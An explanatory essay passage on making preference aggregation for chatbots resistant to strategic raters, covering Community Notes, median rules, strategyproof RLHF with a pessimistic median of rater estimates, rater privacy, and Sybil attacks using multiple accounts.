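The position is the most sensitive part of the record because, for someone who rates notes on political posts, it may come close to a political opinion. X publishes the ratings and the code, so outsiders can calculate the positions too. X protects contributors by not linking their activity to their X profiles. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found contributors became more active and wrote more neutrally after X introduced this protection.

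The same formula wouldn't work directly for a chatbot. Wojcik and colleagues used only notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten, but usually only one person can rate an answer in a private conversation. A reward model could instead estimate an answer's helpfulness and position from its text, and the developer could train the chatbot on helpfulness alone. This would be a version of Barreto and colleagues' shared features with a single taste, and would need rater identifiers for the same reason.

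### Why a median resists exaggeration

A much simpler defence is to replace the mean with the median, the middle value. Suppose five users rate how formal a chatbot should be, from 0 to 100, and their honest answers are 20, 35, 50, 60 and 70. The mean is 47 and the median is 50.

| Ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 35, 50, 60, 70 | 47 | 50 |
| 20, 35, 50, 60, 100 | 53 | 50 |
| 20, 35, 50, 100, 100 | 61 | 50 |

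The user who wants 70 can raise the mean by answering 100, and the user who wants 60 may then do the same. Neither can raise the median this way, because their honest answers are already above it. They could change it only by answering below 50, which would move it further from what they want. Similarly, the two users who want less than 50 could only raise the median, and the user in the middle already has the result they want.

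Taking the median works if each person has one ideal value and likes a result less the further it is from that value. The economist Hervé Moulin established the general result in 1980. The median can fail if people want something else. Hao and Duan (2024) consider raters who each want their own number to be chosen. These raters try to guess where the median will be, and may all settle on an answer that none of them believes.

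A median also ignores expertise. If one of the five users knows the right answer and the other four are guessing, the expert's vote counts no more than the others, however often the expert has been right before.

### Honest reporting and good policy in RLHF

A language model has many qualities, and users express their wishes by choosing between responses. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) extends the median to this case. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others do. In the paper's model, each of k raters labels n pairs of responses. A rater's reward for a response is a weighted sum of d known features, and the developer wants the policy (the trained model) with the highest average reward across raters.

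One of their examples shows why maximising the average invites lies. Suppose responses have two features, such as humour and caution. Response A scores 0.5 on both, while response B scores 0.75 on humour and 0 on caution. The first rater cares only about humour and the second only about caution. If both are honest, A has a total reward of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and B has 0.75, so A wins. If the first rater instead pretends to dislike caution as much as they like humour, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater's reward then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

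The damage can be far greater with more raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one existing method, a single strategic rater can in the worst case reduce the average reward from nearly the maximum to nearly zero.

Without further assumptions, any fully strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best possible average reward, even with unlimited data. The proof treats RLHF as an election and relies on a classic theorem about voting. Roughly, honest voting is always safe only if the rule follows one fixed voter or chooses between two fixed options.

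For example, suppose each of ten raters has a favourite response, worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the others, and an eleventh response is worth 0.9 to everybody. The best policy always gives the eleventh response, for an average reward of 0.9. A rule that gives one rater's favourite has an average of only 0.1, whether it always follows the same rater or picks one at random each time. To find the compromise, a developer has to ask raters how much they like it, and anyone who prefers their own favourite then has a reason to say they hate it.

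### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this result with an extra assumption: the developer can set each feature independently, so that every combination of feature values within some range is possible. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then works as follows. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable.)

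1. Estimate each rater's feature weights from that rater's own labels, using the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Surround each estimate with a region of other plausible weights. The region is smaller if the rater has supplied more labels.
3. Pick one point from each rater's region and take the median of each feature's weight across raters. Repeat for every possible choice of points to obtain a set of plausible medians.
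4. Score each policy by its reward under whichever of these medians is worst for it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

In a simple example, the developer can set one feature, humour, anywhere from −1 to 1. Three raters have estimated weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, each with a margin of 0.3, so the median weight is between 0.2 and 0.8. Since even the lowest possible median is positive, the method sets humour to 1. If the median could have been anywhere from −0.2 to 0.4, raising or lowering humour might have been a mistake, and the method would have left it at 0.

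When the estimates are very precise, only the sign of each median matters, so with an odd number of raters the method amounts to a majority vote on whether to turn each feature up or down. A rater gains nothing by exaggerating a liking for humour, because they stay on the same side of zero. But this only holds if the features can be set separately, and in real responses they are linked. A more detailed answer is usually longer, for instance, so raters who vote for detail are also voting against brevity.

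With limited data, the method is only approximately strategyproof. With probability at least 1 − δ, the most that a rater can gain by misreporting is

C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

C is an unspecified constant. κ measures how poorly the rater's pairs cover the range of possible policies, so it is large if some features hardly vary in the pairs. Quadrupling the number of labels per rater would roughly halve the possible gain.

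A second bound limits how far the average reward falls short of the best possible:

C × √(d × log(k/δ) / k) + C × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

The first term comes from using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second comes from estimating each rater's weights from a limited number of labels. κ* is like κ but concerns only the best policy, and it is determined by the rater whose pairs cover that policy worst.

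The second term is multiplied by k, so adding raters can make the guarantee worse. The table uses ten features and leaves out constants, logarithms and coverage terms, so its values are useful only for comparing rows.

| Raters | Labels per rater | Median term | Estimation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 10.00 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

To benefit from ten times as many raters, the developer would need a thousand times as many labels from each. The true error may be much smaller than this bound, but the PRISM participants each gave far fewer than a thousand labels.

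The median term also relies on the median approaching the mean as raters are added, which needn't happen. If 60% of raters have a weight of 0.1 for humour and 40% have a weight of −1, the median is 0.1 but the mean is −0.34. The method would turn humour up to the maximum although the minimum would give the highest average reward, and more raters wouldn't change this. The median ignores how strongly raters feel, which protects the result from exaggeration but also disregards a minority's sincere strong feelings.

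### Does a median do without profiles?

The developer does not need identifiers to compute the median of the five formality ratings. After deleting the names and shuffling the numbers, the developer would still get a median of 50.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' method takes a median of people's estimated tastes, so the developer must know which labels came from the same rater. The first step produces a list of feature weights for each rater, which requires a long record of their labels and is as revealing as the profiles behind personalised reward models. Although the method protects the model from raters who try to steer it, the developer still learns each rater's tastes.

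Some of this record could stay with the rater. Each user's device could estimate that user's weights and send each one separately, without a name, because the median treats every feature separately. The developer would receive one set of anonymous numbers for humour and another for caution. This is an inference from how medians work, and the published method would need changes because its regions of plausible weights link the features. A developer could also skip the labels and ask users directly how much humour they want.

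Voting on each question separately also avoids linked labels. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that voting between two responses to each query is strategyproof if an extra vote for a response never makes the system less likely to give it. They also show that ordinary RLHF with anonymous labels comes close to such a rule if raters nearly always pick the response they prefer and the training queries resemble those in use. The finished model then has the same overall effect on people as a system that answers each query by picking a rater at random and following their choice. Such a system depends only on how many votes each response received.

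The condition about raters matters. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who slightly prefers A picks it perhaps 60% of the time. If that person picked A every time, they would have more influence than someone who votes as the model expects, but it would be odd to call this lying.

A rule can be strategyproof and still produce poor results, so this result is consistent with the 1/k limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a random rater can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best average reward, for example when most people have a slight preference and a few have a strong opposite one. Such extreme cases didn't arise in their four datasets of real choices, where the rule lost only a limited part of the achievable benefit. One of these datasets contained the preferences of 2,387 people over language model responses.

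### One person with many accounts

These guarantees assume that each account belongs to a different person. Someone who opens several accounts gets several votes, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. In the formality example, the user who wants 70 could open two more accounts and answer 70 from each. The seven ratings would be 20, 35, 50, 60, 70, 70 and 70, with a median of 60. With four extra accounts, the median would be 70.

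Someone would need a huge number of accounts to move the median of a million ratings, but a question about a minor local politician might have only a dozen voters, and a few accounts could be enough to move that median. Caps on each account's influence, like those that user-level differential privacy requires, also fail when one person has many accounts. If no account can have more than 1% of the total weight, a person with 20 accounts can still have 20%.

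Reputation weights make new accounts less useful only if newcomers start with little influence. In Hao and Duan's method, everyone begins with a weight of 1 and weights only fall, so a rater with a ruined reputation could recover it by registering again if newcomers also started at 1. The 2026 paper therefore considers newcomers who start below established raters. This also holds back honest new users, and the paper calculates how long an accurate one needs to catch up. If a newcomer starts with a tenth of a veteran's weight and has an average squared error 0.1 lower than the veteran's, catching up could take more than 80 weeks. That assumes an α of 0.28, which their formula gives for 100 raters over a year of weekly rounds.

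Community Notes has nearly the opposite weakness. Goyal and colleagues explain that the algorithm places a rater with few ratings near the middle of the scale, because it has little evidence for any other position. It then treats the newcomer as neutral, and neutral raters have the most effect on a note's helpfulness.

The usual answer is to make accounts harder to obtain. Wojcik and colleagues report that in the first trial, Twitter accepted only people with a phone number from a trusted US carrier, two-factor authentication and no rule violation in the past year. Contributors now need a verified phone number and at least six months on X, according to Mohammadi and colleagues. Such checks make a thousand accounts expensive, though someone with two phones can still have two accounts.

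Phone number checks also create the kind of record that a simple median avoids. A phone number identifies someone far more directly than a random code, and if a company stores it with the person's votes, a single leak could expose both. Some people would rather not vote than give their number, and those with unpopular views may have the most reason to stay away.

A separate service could reduce the risk by checking identities and giving each person a single-use code for each question, so that the developer never receives names. The service and the developer could still match votes to people by comparing records, and the service would have to keep a list of who had received a code so that nobody could claim a second one.
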